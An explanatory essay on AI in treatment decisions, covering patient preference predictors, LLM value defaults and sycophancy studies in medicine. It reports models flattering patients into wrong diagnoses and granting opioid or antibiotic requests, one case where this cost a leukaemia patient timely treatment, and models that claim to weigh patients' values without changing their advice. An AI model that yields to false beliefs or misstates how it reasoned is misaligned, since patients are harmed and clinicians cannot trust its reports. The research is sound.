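In 2007 Shalowitz and colleagues suggested asking a computer instead. In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, they imagine a 70-year-old Native American man with a PhD and severe Alzheimer's disease who develops pneumonia. If nobody knows whether he would want antibiotics, the program predicts it from the preferences of similar people. Annette Rid and David Wendler developed this idea into a formal proposal in 2014, the patient preference predictor. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026), it would work roughly like this:

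1. Researchers survey a large sample of the public about their backgrounds, attitudes and experience of illness, and ask what treatment they would want in various situations.
2. A statistical model learns how the answers vary with characteristics such as age, education and religion.
3. When a patient loses capacity, the clinician enters the patient's characteristics and medical situation.
4. The model estimates the probability that the patient would want the treatment.

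Someone must still decide how to act on that probability. Suppose the model gives a 70% chance that the man would refuse antibiotics. If letting him die against his wishes is three times as bad as treating him against his wishes, doctors should withhold them only when the chance of refusal exceeds 75%, so they should treat him. Following the more likely answer would count the two errors as equally bad. Using the predictor therefore requires a decision threshold, as breast screening does, but the patient can no longer help to set it.

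### Predicting from the patient's own words

Earp and colleagues propose a personalised patient preference predictor, or P4. Developers would fine-tune a large language model, which means training it further, on text from the patient. This might include emails, blog posts, medical records and transcripts of conversations with doctors. People could also answer questionnaires or choose between hypothetical treatments in advance. If the patient had left too little material, relatives could answer questions about her.

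The developers could give medical records more influence than shopping history by training the model on them more times. Doctors or relatives would then ask the model which treatment the patient would want, how sure she would be, and how much say she would want her family to have. A survey might show that most women similar to the 26-year-old would refuse the feeding tube, while her own writing suggested that she would want to keep it. Such a model might also make predictions for situations that no survey had covered.

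It could also produce reasons. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email in which a man says he would never want to live like his friend's father, who could not communicate after a stroke. As with the reasons offered to Alice and Hal in the cancer examples, the email might not have produced the prediction. But relatives can check that it exists and discuss what he meant, which they cannot do with a percentage alone.

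### The first tests

Earp and colleagues wrote in 2026 that they had not yet finished or formally tested a detailed prototype of the P4. Other researchers have tested simpler predictors.

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* presents what Starke and colleagues (2025) describe as the first patient preference predictor to use machine learning. They built three models using data on 1,811 participants in the Swiss survey. One used only demographic facts, another used information hospitals are likely to have on record, and the third added richer information about the person's preferences. They repeatedly trained the models on four fifths of the participants and tested them on the rest. The models predicted whether people would want CPR with up to 70.6% accuracy, and all three did better than the participants' partners.

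That improves on the partners' predictions, but by less on a simple rule. Guessing "yes" for everyone would have been right about 63% of the time if the share wanting CPR was the same as in Meier's sample. The survey question described by Meier and colleagues also concerned a cardiac arrest in the person's current state of health, whereas hospitals would mostly need predictions for people who had become much sicker.

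Language models have reached similar figures. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* (2026), Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues showed GPT-4 some of a patient's choices between treatments, and it predicted others with 70.5% accuracy. In one experiment, accuracy rose from 53% with 5 sample choices to 64% with 10, then levelled off. An account of the method, *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences*, describes 50 artificial patients, based on real choices about cancer care, who each answered 48 questions in which two treatments differed in survival, health limitations and cost. The same group notes in *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* that the accuracy of about 70% comes from data in which patients had similar preferences. It remains unclear whether the models can predict the choices of people who differ from the average, who most need a personal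 prediction.

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) gives some reason to doubt that language models can make such predictions well, although it tested moral judgements about allocating kidneys rather than treatment choices. Showing language models 20 of a person's earlier decisions barely improved the models' predictions of that person's other decisions. Simple statistical models fitted to the same examples did much better, so the examples contained useful information that the language models failed to use. Fine-tuning, as Earp and colleagues propose, might work better than placing examples in a prompt.

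The test closest to their proposal is by Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025), in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*. They asked 15 people aged 40 or over in Singapore to train a program called ACPAgent to decide about CPR on their behalf. It ran on GPT-4o without fine-tuning. Participants entered the activities they valued, their goals for care, and how much pain and cost they would accept for a longer life. In each of five scenarios, they first made their own choice, then saw the program's recommendation and reasons and said whether they agreed. Their feedback went into the prompt for the next scenario.

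Participants agreed with 65 of the 75 recommendations (86.7%). In nine of these cases, the program recommended the opposite of what the person had just chosen, and the person then accepted its answer. The program matched people's own first choices in 56 of the 75 cases (75%). The table compares this with a rule that gives everyone the most common answer for each scenario, based on the individual choices that Sim and colleagues report.

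| Scenario | Wanted CPR (of 15) | Program matched first choice | Most common answer matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatable illness | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Incurable cancer, still fairly well | 8 | 12 | 8 |
| Bedbound after chemotherapy | 3 | 8 | 12 |
| Dependent and in a nursing home | 6 | 12 | 9 |
| Weeks to live, with relatives in disagreement | 3 | 12 | 12 |
| Total | 32 of 75 | 56 of 75 | 53 of 75 |

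The rule has an unfair advantage because it uses the answers it is meant to predict. Personal information improved the overall score by only three cases. It raised the score in the two scenarios where people disagreed most and lowered it in the third, where nearly everyone refused CPR. With 15 participants, this is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the Swiss results, in which a fixed rule did best where people agreed.

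Earp and colleagues cite a study that used two-hour interviews to simulate 1,052 people, and suggest that 85% accuracy in medicine would far exceed what most relatives achieve. But the study calculated its 85% by dividing the rate at which the simulations matched people's survey answers by the rate at which those people repeated their own answers two weeks later. If people repeated 80% of their answers, for example, the simulations would have been right about 68% of the time. The survey was also about social attitudes, not medical treatment.

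### What the evidence can hide

A prediction can draw on the groups a person belongs to, what the person has said, and what the person has done. Group membership works best for people whose views are close to their group's average. It can also lead a prediction to mistake a person's circumstances for their wishes. Earp and colleagues list insurance status among the characteristics a survey might record. If people with poor insurance refuse expensive treatment more often, they may do so because they fear the bill, and the prediction would then be wrong for a patient whose care is free.

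Past statements are more personal, but people often adjust them to an audience. Critics of the P4 point out that people use social media posts to present their lives as they want others to see them. Earp and colleagues reply that people planning their future care may also try to make a good impression, for instance by stressing family or religious values. Statements are also hard to interpret without their context. For example, someone could sensibly want CPR in their current health but refuse life-prolonging treatment if they were unlikely to recover. Meier and colleagues call these answers inconsistent, although their two questions concerned those different situations.

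Past behaviour can show what people did when the choice was real, but medical records often show what somebody else chose. A team planning a resuscitation tool at a university hospital wrote on a BMJ blog that it could not easily decide what to train the tool to predict. The options included the resuscitation status a patient had on record, the status the patient would have wanted, and the likelihood that staff would attempt CPR. Where CPR is the default, a record that permits it may mean only that nobody asked the patient. Records also reflect what insurers will cover. A program trained on the records of the Korean patients whose insurance did not cover regorafenib might treat the older drug as their preference.

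Even a patient's own decisions may not reflect their deeper values. Earp and colleagues discuss someone who refused drugs through a drip because of a morbid fear of needles. They argue that a predictor should identify treatment that fits the person's deeper values, not repeat a refusal caused by fear. This is reasonable, but it makes the predictor harder to test, because researchers have so far scored predictors against the choices people say they would make. Those scores cannot show whether a predictor has identified deeper values. Someone also has to decide which choices express those values and which come from fear.

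### Whether a correct guess respects autonomy

Correctly predicting a patient's choice does not let her make it, just as correctly guessing a neighbour's vote does not let the neighbour vote. Daus (2025), in *Personalized patient preference predictors, being-towards-death and human autonomy*, similarly objects that autonomy has value beyond satisfying a person's preferences. Other critics argue that a program cannot respect a patient's autonomy because it does not appreciate the reasons behind her preferences.

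Earp and colleagues answer the second point with the case of a relative who accurately reports what a patient said she wanted but does not know her reasons. Few people would say that following this report fails to respect her. Daus's objection is harder to answer, but it also applies to relatives, since their guesses are not the patient's own decisions either. The best reply is to let people decide in advance whether to have a predictor, what data it may use, and whether its prediction should outweigh their family's view. Using it would then carry out the patient's own choice. This does not help patients who never had the chance to consent, and Earp and colleagues take no position on whether to use a P4 for them.

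*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026) states another objection, that decisions should reflect a patient's own values and not broad correlations with race, age or social position. The 26-year-old could fairly complain that doctors had removed her feeding tube because of what other young women wanted. The P4 is meant to avoid this, but it might only appear to. Georg Starke and Ralf Jox warn that a fine-tuned model could default to the views most common in its original training data. Language models also have leanings when given no information about a patient's values, as Basu (2026) found in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*. The P4 would then be presenting a group average as a personal prediction. Developers could check for this by training the model on a different person's writing and seeing whether its answers change.

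A hospital that refuses to use group information and gives CPR to every patient who has left no instructions still treats them all as one type. For a patient with no relatives and no useful records, a prediction based on similar people may be closer to what she wanted than that default. In Sim's study, 6 of the 15 participants could not name anyone they would trust to decide for them.

### Wishes that change with illness

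A healthy person may say, "If I lose my legs, I wouldn't want to live." In an interview with the Harvard Gazette (2025), a clinician warns against taking such statements as final, because some people report a better quality of life a year after a devastating injury, including paralysis of all four limbs, than before it. Preferences can also change faster. Nine of Sim's 15 participants revised at least one during a single workshop. The activities they valued stayed fairly stable, while their goals for care and the pain or cost they would accept varied more. One participant cut both ratings from 5 to 1 after reading about a long stay in a nursing home.

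Earp and colleagues argue that a P4 could use information from recent weeks, whereas an advance directive may be many years old. That helps if the patient's views changed before she lost capacity, but not if they would have changed afterwards, because she left no record of living with the condition. Researchers could survey people who have adapted to it and predict that she would adapt too, but they would then be predicting what she would come to want. Substituted judgment, as Earp and colleagues understand it, aims at the values she held when she could last decide. Designers must decide which of the two a P4 should predict, however accurate it is.

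### Whether families lose their place

A predictor might also weaken relatives' role in the decision. *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* (2024), an editorial, describes adult children deciding whether their mother, who has sepsis and brain damage, should have dialysis. It warns that families and clinicians may feel bound to follow a prediction. A daughter who disagreed with the program might feel she had to prove it wrong.

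Earp and colleagues reply that using the P4 would be optional, that people would remain responsible for the decision, and that relatives might be relieved not to make it alone. They also cite research in which only 21.8% of patients still gave priority to their family's involvement after learning how often relatives are mistaken. But a reviewer of their 2026 paper thought families might feel obliged to use even an optional tool, and Earp and colleagues accept this could happen. They recommend small, carefully controlled trials that would measure such pressure.

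At current accuracy, families have little reason to defer to a program's prediction. Suppose that on yes-or-no questions a program is right 70% of the time and a relative 68%, and that their errors are unrelated. The program would be right in only about 52% of the cases where they disagree, while both would be right in about 83% of the cases where they agree. So the program would be nearly useless for settling a family dispute, but it could reassure relatives who already agree with it. That reassurance would be weaker if both tended to make the same mistakes.

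### When old statements and present behaviour conflict

Suppose Ruth wrote to her sister at 62 that she would not want doctors to treat an infection if she ever stopped recognising her children. She never made this a formal refusal, which doctors might have had to follow. She is now 80, has dementia and no longer recognises her children. She enjoys her meals, hums along to the radio and takes her tablets willingly. She has pneumonia, and antibiotics would probably cure it.

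A predictor based on surveys would probably predict that Ruth would refuse, since most people answering such surveys would be imagining dementia without having it. A P4 trained on her letters would predict the same, and so might relatives who remember her at 62. Their agreement would be no more reassuring than any one prediction alone, because all three describe the earlier Ruth.

Earp and colleagues say that doctors should ask about a patient's current attitudes, which may be clues to her earlier preferences or deserve consideration in their own right. Ruth's pleasure in the radio is weak evidence of what she meant at 62, but it may be a reason to treat her now. No prediction can settle how much weight that reason deserves. If the developers trained the P4 on her carers' notes as well as her letters, the number of training passes over each would help determine how much weight it gave her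 present attitudes, possibly without anyone having discussed it.

It would be more useful to find out why Ruth wrote the letter. If she feared being frightened and distressed, her fear has not come true, and the letter gives little reason to withhold antibiotics. If she thought that living without knowing her children would betray everything she cared about, her objection still applies even though she is content now. A program that searched her letters for such reasons would help her family more than one that reported an 82% chance of refusal. If the reason remained unclear, the family should probably accept the antibiotics, because Ruth takes tablets without distress and they could still change their minds after treatment. A feeding tube that she kept pulling out would be different, because her old wishes and present behaviour would both count against it.

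### Patients who can still be asked

It would be better to learn people's wishes before they lose capacity, and Heidi Mertes, a critic of the P4, argues that advance directives are a simple tool that would do this. Earp and colleagues reply that decades of effort have persuaded too few people to write them. They also cite a review that found no evidence that planning ahead makes care more likely to match patients' goals. That finding is also a problem for their own proposal, because if doctors do not act on written wishes, they may not act on predicted ones either.

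Prediction could instead help people state their wishes. Some commentators suggest that a P4 could fill in a person's advance directive for them to correct and approve. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes a project in Singapore to build a "patient co-pilot", which would learn a person's priorities from a series of scenarios, suggest treatments and point out inconsistencies. This could help someone who knows what matters to them but cannot tell which treatment fits those priorities.

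The danger is that the program's suggestion will change the person's answer. In Sim's study, the suggestion differed from people's first choice 19 times, and in nine of those cases they switched to it. Some may have noticed a consideration they had missed, while others may have deferred to a confident explanation. NUS Medicine cites the 86.7% agreement as an early result for its project, but that figure includes all nine switches as successes.

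Sim and colleagues could detect these changes only because participants chose before seeing the recommendation. With a prefilled form, nobody could tell what the patient would have said on her own. Clinicians should therefore ask first, then use the prediction to raise questions, such as why someone who values independence above all would want CPR if bedbound. If a patient finds a blank form too daunting, the program could offer two opposite answers with a reason for each. The record should also show which answers the patient gave and which she left unchanged, so that nobody later mistakes the program's guess for her own answer.

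## Language models: how far stated values change the advice

Yu and colleagues gave GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, the case of the 14-year-old boy who might take growth hormone. They kept the facts the same but told it to answer as the boy's doctor, as his insurance company and as his parents. According to Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025), GPT-4 recommended treatment when answering as the doctor and gave a scientifically grounded argument for denying it when answering as the insurer.

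Yu and colleagues call this "tunability" and consider it desirable. A patient could use it to get advice that reflects his own view of the risks, but a drug company or an insurer could use it too. Organisations that build products on language models usually write standing instructions that patients never see. A boy who read only the insurer's version would find a respectable medical argument, with no sign that a different instruction would have produced the opposite advice. Watson for Oncology ranked everyone's treatments by the same partly hidden priority, but a language model can have a different priority in each product that uses it.

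The example is one case, tested on an old model, and it shows only that instructions can change the advice. Speaking for an insurer is also a different task from advising a patient who has said what matters to her.

### A default that nobody declared

Unlike the AI Clinician, a language model has no declared objective for treatment. Its developers first train it to predict text. People then write sample answers and rank the model's outputs, and further training makes the preferred kinds of answer more likely. For InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, about 40 contractors did the writing and ranking. They may never have thought about cancer treatment, but training still leaves a model with a default value orientation. This is the trade-off the model makes when it has no information about the patient's values, and it works like a fixed objective for patients who don't state any.

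Basu, a physician in San Francisco, measured the defaults of four models in February 2026 and tested how far patients' statements moved them. The experiment used two cases, drawn from the notes of health workers who serve people on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. One patient was having chemotherapy and had no primary care doctor. The other had chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder. Each case ended either with no stated preference or with one of 12 statements:

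| Topic | One statement | The opposite statement |
|---|---|---|
| Quality or length of life | Quality matters more than length | Live as long as possible, despite side effects |
| Risk | Will take higher risks for a better outcome | Prefers the safest option |
| Cost | Cost is no concern | Needs a cheaper option |
| Natural treatment | Wants approaches without drugs first | Prefers conventional medicine |
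| Burden | Can handle a complex plan | Needs a simple plan |
| Autonomy | Wants to hear every option and decide | Wants the doctor to decide |

Two cases, 13 conditions and four models made 104 trials. In each one, the model gave a recommendation and scored its own aggressiveness from 1 (most conservative) to 5 (most aggressive). Basu calculated four measures:

- The default value orientation is the average score when the patient states no preference. Basu also recorded a default score for risk.
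- The value sensitivity index is the size of the change from that default, divided by 4, the largest change the scale allows.
- The directional concordance rate is the share of statements that moved the score the expected way. It covers only the first four topics, or eight statements, because burden and autonomy should affect the complexity of the plan or the number of options.
- The value acknowledgment rate is the share of trials with a stated preference in which the model reported taking the patient's values into account.

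| Model | Default aggressiveness | Average shift in points | Share of largest possible shift | Statements that moved the score the expected way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.6 | 16% | 6 of 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 27% | 8 of 8 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.7 | 18% | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.5 | 13% | 5 of 8 |

The paper's text also gives these shifts as 3% to 7% of the maximum. These percentages do not fit the paper's own measure and seem to come from dividing by 4 twice.

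All four models acknowledged the patient's values every time. This is weaker evidence of attention than it sounds, because Basu instructed them to include stated preferences in their reasoning and to answer yes or no on whether they had. The models answered "yes" whether their advice changed a lot, a little or not at all. A doctor who reads that a model has considered the patient's wishes therefore learns almost nothing about whether those wishes affected the advice.

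It is harder to judge whether the shifts were too small. A model that starts at 2 can fall by only one point for a patient who wants gentler treatment. Claude and Gemini started there, and moved two points for patients who wanted the longest life but half a point or less for those who put quality first. GPT-5.2 started higher and moved more for the patients who put quality first. The average shift over all the statements therefore includes patients who already agreed with the default and needed little change.

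No one also established how far the advice should have moved. In the laryngeal example, a patient who values life without a voice at 0.9 and one who values it at 1 should both have surgery, so a model that gave them the same advice would be right. A doctor would have to work out which statements should change the treatment in each case, and Basu plans a panel of clinicians for a larger study.

### Six attempts to make a model more responsive

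Basu then tried six changes to the instructions, using only GPT-5.2 and the heart case, for another 78 trials.

| Change to the instructions | Share of largest possible shift | Statements that moved the score the expected way |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 4 of 8 |
| List the patient's values before recommending | 15% | 4 of 8 |
| Score each treatment on several criteria | 23% | 5 of 8 |
| Explain what would change if the patient held the opposite values | 23% | 4 of 8 |
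| Give examples of values changing advice | 23% | 4 of 8 |
| Have a second prompt audit the advice | 17% | 4 of 8 |
| Have the model report its own default | 23% | 5 of 8 |

None of the effects was statistically significant, and the best two remedies gained a single statement out of eight. The audit could not have helped, because Basu recorded the auditor's criticisms without returning them to the model. The significance test also suited the question poorly, because it compared the scores with and without each remedy. A successful remedy would raise some scores and lower others, and those changes would partly cancel out. The results give no reason to rely on better instructions, though they do not show that such instructions are useless.

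The experiment is a pilot. It had two cases and ran each trial once, and developers have since replaced all four models. The models also scored their own advice, so a model could switch from recommending a procedure to recommending tablets and still report a 3. Even the effect of putting quality of life first is uncertain. The paper lists it as significant, but its p-value of 0.002 is above the paper's corrected threshold of about 0.001.

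### A larger test against physicians

Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) avoided self-scoring in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* by making models choose between two treatments. They wrote 50 dilemmas with the help of a language model, and physicians edited many and approved all of them. In one, a baby born at 25 weeks has severe bleeding in the brain, and the parents want intensive care to continue. The choice is to continue it or to take the baby off the ventilator and give comfort care. Twelve models answered each dilemma ten times, and 25 American physicians answered once.

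The physicians often disagreed, and in 24 of the 50 cases neither option won more than 70% of their votes. Each model, however, nearly always gave the same answer when asked about a case repeatedly. The typical model did so at least nine times out of ten in 82% of cases. The models' explanations were more balanced than their decisions, mentioning on average 86% of the values at stake on the two sides. When the researchers dropped the instruction to choose, about 99% of responses still recommended one of the two options.

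Chandak and colleagues tested whether stated values affected the verdict by reversing the value-laden phrases in each case, for example by describing a patient who preferred treatment A as preferring treatment B. Three models changed 23% of their decisions on average after the reversal, compared with 3% when they answered the original case again and less than 9% when the researchers reworded the case without changing its meaning. The models therefore responded to values and not just to wording, but about three quarters of their decisions stayed the same.

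Some of the reversed phrases concerned harm or fairness rather than the patient's wishes, and other facts in a case may justify the same decision either way. The figure therefore does not mean that the models ignored the patient three times out of four. The physicians never saw the reversed versions, so nobody knows how often they would have changed their minds.

The researchers also estimated how much weight each model gave to four values common in medical ethics: autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm and justice. They labelled each option as promoting, violating or not affecting each value, then found the weights that best explained the choices. The physicians as a group gave autonomy 43.7% of the total weight. All 12 models gave it less, from 31.2% for Gemini 3 Pro down to 6.1% for GPT-5.2. Since the cases state what the patient or family wants, this suggests that the models overrode those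 wishes more readily than the physicians did. The shares are rough, because when physicians relabelled the options, the top-ranked value changed for half the models.

Most models still fell within the range of individual physicians, and they differed from one another about as much as physicians do. That variety is little help to a patient who consults only one model. The women of Rapid City could in principle have found a surgeon elsewhere who offered lumpectomy, but when a hospital buys one model, all its patients get the same default.

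Chandak and colleagues leave open whether anyone can reliably steer a model towards a particular patient's priorities. In an earlier test, Isaac Kohane, a Harvard physician and researcher, chose which patient should come first in each of 200 pairs and compared three models' choices with his own. Harvard Magazine reports that after he gave the models sample decisions to follow, GPT-4 agreed with him more, but Claude agreed with him less and became less consistent with its own earlier answers. The test used one doctor's judgement and models that are now old, but it shows that trying to bring a model closer to someone's values can have the opposite effect.

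### Labels for values

If training gives every model a default, its developer or an outside tester could at least publish that default. In February 2026, *NEJM AI* published a proposal for a "Values In the Model" label for medical AI, roughly like the nutrition label on food. University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?* describes the paper as led by Kohane and part of a project on responsible AI in healthcare.

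One of the proposal's examples is a 60-year-old man with lower back pain. A system shaped by a hospital that is paid for each procedure recommends an MRI scan to rule out rare but serious causes. A system tuned by an insurer recommends waiting and trying physical therapy. Doctors could defend either recommendation, and the man cannot see that the scan earns the hospital money or that waiting saves the insurer money.

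The other example has no obvious financial motive. A young woman is in hospital with heart complications of anorexia. She refuses supplements and is eating no better after 24 hours, but her weight is stable. Should doctors feed her through a tube against her will? Among clinicians, 47% put her autonomy first and 53% put preventing imminent harm first. Of fourteen language models, some recommended the tube, some deferred to her and some advised doctors to wait and watch.

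The proposal would test every system on a large library of such cases. Patients, clinicians, insurers, ethicists, health service leaders and policy makers would help to build the library, and each system's choices would be compared with theirs. A label could show that a system's choices usually match those of most insurers but not those of most patients. It would also show whether the system leans towards intervention or caution, and towards autonomy or preventing harm, and whether its developer had tuned it to recommend more procedures or to cut costs. Decisions about money and resources would appear separately from trade-offs within one patient's care.

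Such a label would need to be quite detailed. In Basu's experiment, GPT-5.2 had a default of 4 for the heart case and 3 for the cancer case, so one figure for all of medicine could mislead. The label would also go out of date. When Chandak and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, its weight on autonomy was 12.0%, about double GPT-5.2's, and its usual recommendation differed in 6 of the 50 cases.

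The default can even depend on who seems to be asking. Narayan, Mariajoseph and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations*, gave three models the records of 67 real patients with unruptured brain aneurysms, weak bulges in an artery. Doctors can monitor an aneurysm, fill it with coils from inside the artery, or clip it in open surgery. When the researchers rewrote a clinician's summary in the patient's voice, without adding any feelings or wishes, Gemini's recommendations to clip fell from 17 to 5 and ChatGPT's from 17 to 8. A label based on cases written for clinicians might not describe the advice patients get at home.

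### Whether disclosure is enough

Disclosure solves much of the problem of hidden financial motives, because a man who knows that an insurer tuned the system has a reason to ask someone else about the scan. Knowing the system's default for trade-offs within one patient's care helps only if someone can then correct for it.

A model that adjusts its advice slightly to a patient's stated values, and says so, may be harder to correct than one that doesn't adjust at all. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model's label gives its default aggressiveness as 4 and a patient's values call for a 2. If the model ignored what patients say, her doctor could tell from the label that its advice was too aggressive for her. But if the model moves to 3.4 and says it has considered her wish to avoid side effects, its advice appears already adjusted for her, so the doctor has less reason to correct it further.

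A useful label would therefore also state how often the advice changes when a patient's values should change it. Basu's measures could be a starting point, once clinicians have judged which changes are appropriate. Measuring agreement with patients as a group can't replace this, because a system that always recommends what the majority prefers gives everyone else the wrong advice.

Chandak and colleagues raise the possibility of consulting several models with different priorities. This would at least show a patient that the answer depends on values. But choosing which models to include and how to combine their answers would also involve value judgements.

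### When a model yields too easily

A model that changed its advice after every remark would be no better. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* defines sycophancy as output that affirms users' beliefs whether or not they are correct. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) describes an elderly man with leukaemia whose chatbot convinced him, wrongly, that he had a rare complication and that his oncologist's treatment would make him worse. He refused the treatment, and by the time he relented it was too late. His refusal rested on a false belief that the chatbot had reinforced, so it only looked like an informed choice.

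Manoranjan and colleagues measured how often this kind of agreement happens. A simulated patient described symptoms to one of nine models, then insisted over three turns on a wrong diagnosis without adding any medical information. The models adopted the patient's diagnosis 23.2% of the time overall, and 32.1% of the time when it was a plausible alternative. The newest models in the study, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, adopted plausible alternatives 10.7% and 15.7% of the time. Some models accepted a disease the researchers had invented. Gemma-3-27B, an older open model, did so half the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 never did.

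When the patient insisted on a plausible alternative diagnosis, GPT-5.6 Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of conversations, usually to one that neither it nor the patient had first proposed. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) reports that models gave in to false medical claims nearly three times as often when the user disputed an answer already given as when the claim was in the first question. This is a problem for shared decision-making, in which patients are supposed to question a first recommendation.

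Patients also press for particular treatments. *SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulated 1,425 emergency visits in which a patient kept asking for something that guidelines advise against. The 19 models had the guidelines in their instructions but still agreed to 44.0% of requests for a CT scan for a low-risk headache, 37.9% of requests for antibiotics for a viral sinus infection and 27.2% of requests for opioids for new back pain. One model agreed every time and two never did. Expressing fear, persisting and making claims about published studies worked about equally well.

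Peng and colleagues count every agreement as a failure. That seems right for antibiotics, which do not work against a virus. The headache scan is less clear. A patient may understand that a tumour is very unlikely and still accept the radiation and the risk of a false alarm for peace of mind. That patient is expressing a value, much as Carol did when she wanted a recall at 2%. Other people's need for the scanner may still be a reason to refuse, but a model that refused every request that departed from a guideline would again be following a fixed objective.

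The aneurysm study shows how hard it can be to tell responsiveness from sycophancy. In two conditions, the patient added that they were anxious, either about having treatment or about leaving the aneurysm alone. Between 78% and 97% of definite recommendations stayed the same. Of those that changed, 18 moved away from the specialist team's decision and 10 moved towards it. Narayan and colleagues treat moves away from the team as harmful. But the team made one decision for each patient and did not reconsider it for a patient who feared surgery, so some of the 18 changes may have suited the patient better.

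When patients expressed anxiety about treatment, Claude Opus 4.6 became non-committal in ten cases where it had recommended treatment. That is unhelpful if the patient wanted an answer, but reasonable if it leads to a conversation about what frightens them. Gemini mainly changed its tone. It opened 85% of its replies to patients who feared leaving the aneurysm untreated with empathy, yet recommended treatment for 20 of them, compared with 21 when the same patients expressed no anxiety. As in Basu's experiment, a model could acknowledge what a patient had said without changing its advice.

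### Separating values from beliefs

Patients are the authority on how much they mind an outcome, but not on how likely it is. A single remark often contains both kinds of claim. In the oxaliplatin example, the drug raised the share of patients free of cancer from 75% to 80%, but 30% of the survivors who took it had numb hands. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she would hate numb hands and that the drug always causes them, and further questions show that she values life with numbness at 0.9. With the true risk, the drug scores 0.78 against 0.75, so she should take it. If the chatbot accepts her claim that the drug always causes numbness, the drug's score falls to 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The chatbot would then recommend against the drug, which would seem to respect her wishes but would be the wrong advice by her own values.

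A better reply would correct the risk to 30% and ask how much the numbness would affect her life. It would also check whether she still means a remark she made on a bad day, especially before changing a decision she cannot reverse. This takes longer, but most cancer treatment, unlike treatment for septic shock, can wait for a second conversation.

Some developers are using language models mainly to prepare patients to discuss treatment with their doctor. *An LLM-based decision aid for collaborative decision-making in juvenile idiopathic arthritis* describes a tool that helps patients with arthritis that began in childhood think about their preferences before seeing a specialist. Rheumatologists found that most of its output acceptably acknowledged what patients had said, but agreement on which treatment to recommend was low. The study presents the tool as an aid to discussion with a doctor,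 not a source of treatment decisions.

Testers could check for both failures by changing one case in two ways. The advice should change if the patient's values differ enough to make another treatment better, but not if the patient only adds a false claim or insists. None of these studies made both changes, but two of them tested Claude Sonnet 4.5. It refused all 75 unsuitable requests in the emergency simulations, and in Basu's trials its advice moved by an average of 0.7 points when patients stated their values. The cases were too different to prove much, but the results suggest that a model can resist pressure without ignoring what patients want.

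## Knee replacement: AI predicts the outcomes, patient and clinician weigh them

A language model that recommends a treatment can give a patient's values too little weight or go along with a mistaken belief. Some developers avoid both errors by building software that predicts outcomes without recommending a treatment. The patient and clinician then decide how much each outcome matters. Researchers have tested this design on people with osteoarthritis of the knee, which damages the joint and makes walking painful.

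These patients can try exercise, weight loss, painkillers or injections, or have the joint replaced. Surgery can relieve pain that nothing else has helped, but it carries risks and recovery takes months, so the best choice depends on the patient's preferences.

### How the decision aid works

Jayakumar, Moore and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Patient Decision Aid vs Educational Material*, tested Joint Insights, a decision aid from the company OM1. Jayakumar, Rathouz and colleagues (2025), in *Shared decision making using digital twins in knee osteoarthritis care*, then ran a larger trial of the same aid. The aid has three parts:

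- An education module explains the disease, compares the treatments and tests what the patient has learned.
- A preferences module asks how much lasting pain relief the patient wants, how ready they are to take time off to recover, and how much surgical risk they would accept.
- A prediction module estimates the patient's chance of meaningful improvement after a knee replacement, the risk of complications, and the chance that pain, stiffness and quality of life will improve.

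The developers trained the prediction model on data from more than 700,000 knee replacement patients. It uses details such as age, weight, smoking, other illnesses, X-ray findings and the patient's own ratings of their knee. The patient and surgeon both receive a report with the forecasts and a summary of the patient's preferences, and discuss it together. Unlike the decision analysis program in the DiAMOND trial, the program does not combine the forecasts and preferences into a score, so it makes no recommendation.

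The forecasts are useful but rough. About 20% of people who have a knee replacement do not improve meaningfully. Given one patient who improved and one who did not, the model gives the better forecast to the one who improved 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Jayakumar and colleagues acknowledge that no peer-reviewed paper describes how the developers built and tested the model.

### What the trials found

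Both trials randomly assigned patients to the whole aid or to the education module alone.

| | 2021, whole aid | 2021, education only | 2025, whole aid | 2025, education only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 69 | 60 | 101 | 100 |
| Decision quality (out of 100) | 68.9 | 48.8 | 84.4 | 71.4 |
| Gave less than the top rating for shared decision-making | 12% | 47% | 32% | 41% |
| Had a knee replacement | 23% | 12% | 25% | 15% |
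| Average rise in knee score (out of 100) | 11.9 | 7.1 | 31.6 | 10.5 |

Decision quality, the main measure, improved in both trials. The name is a little misleading, because the score comes from five questions about the consultation. They cover whether the clinician offered a choice, how much the two discussed the reasons for and against surgery, and whether the clinician asked what the patient wanted. A patient could give the consultation full marks and still choose a treatment that suits them badly. *An individualized patient-reported outcome measure (PROM) based patient decision aid*, the protocol for a trial of another knee decision aid, uses a stricter standard, under which a good decision requires that the patient know the facts and that the treatment match their values.

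The 2025 trial also measured treatment concordance, which is whether patients received the treatment they said they wanted: 91% did with the whole aid and 76% with education alone. Concordance does not establish value congruence. Susan, the 78-year-old who regretted her mastectomy, would have counted as concordant because she agreed to the operation and had it.

The 2021 trial found a clear benefit on a separate rating of shared decision-making, but the difference in the larger trial could easily be due to chance. Jayakumar and colleagues suggest that this rating may measure the quality of a knee consultation less directly than their main measure.

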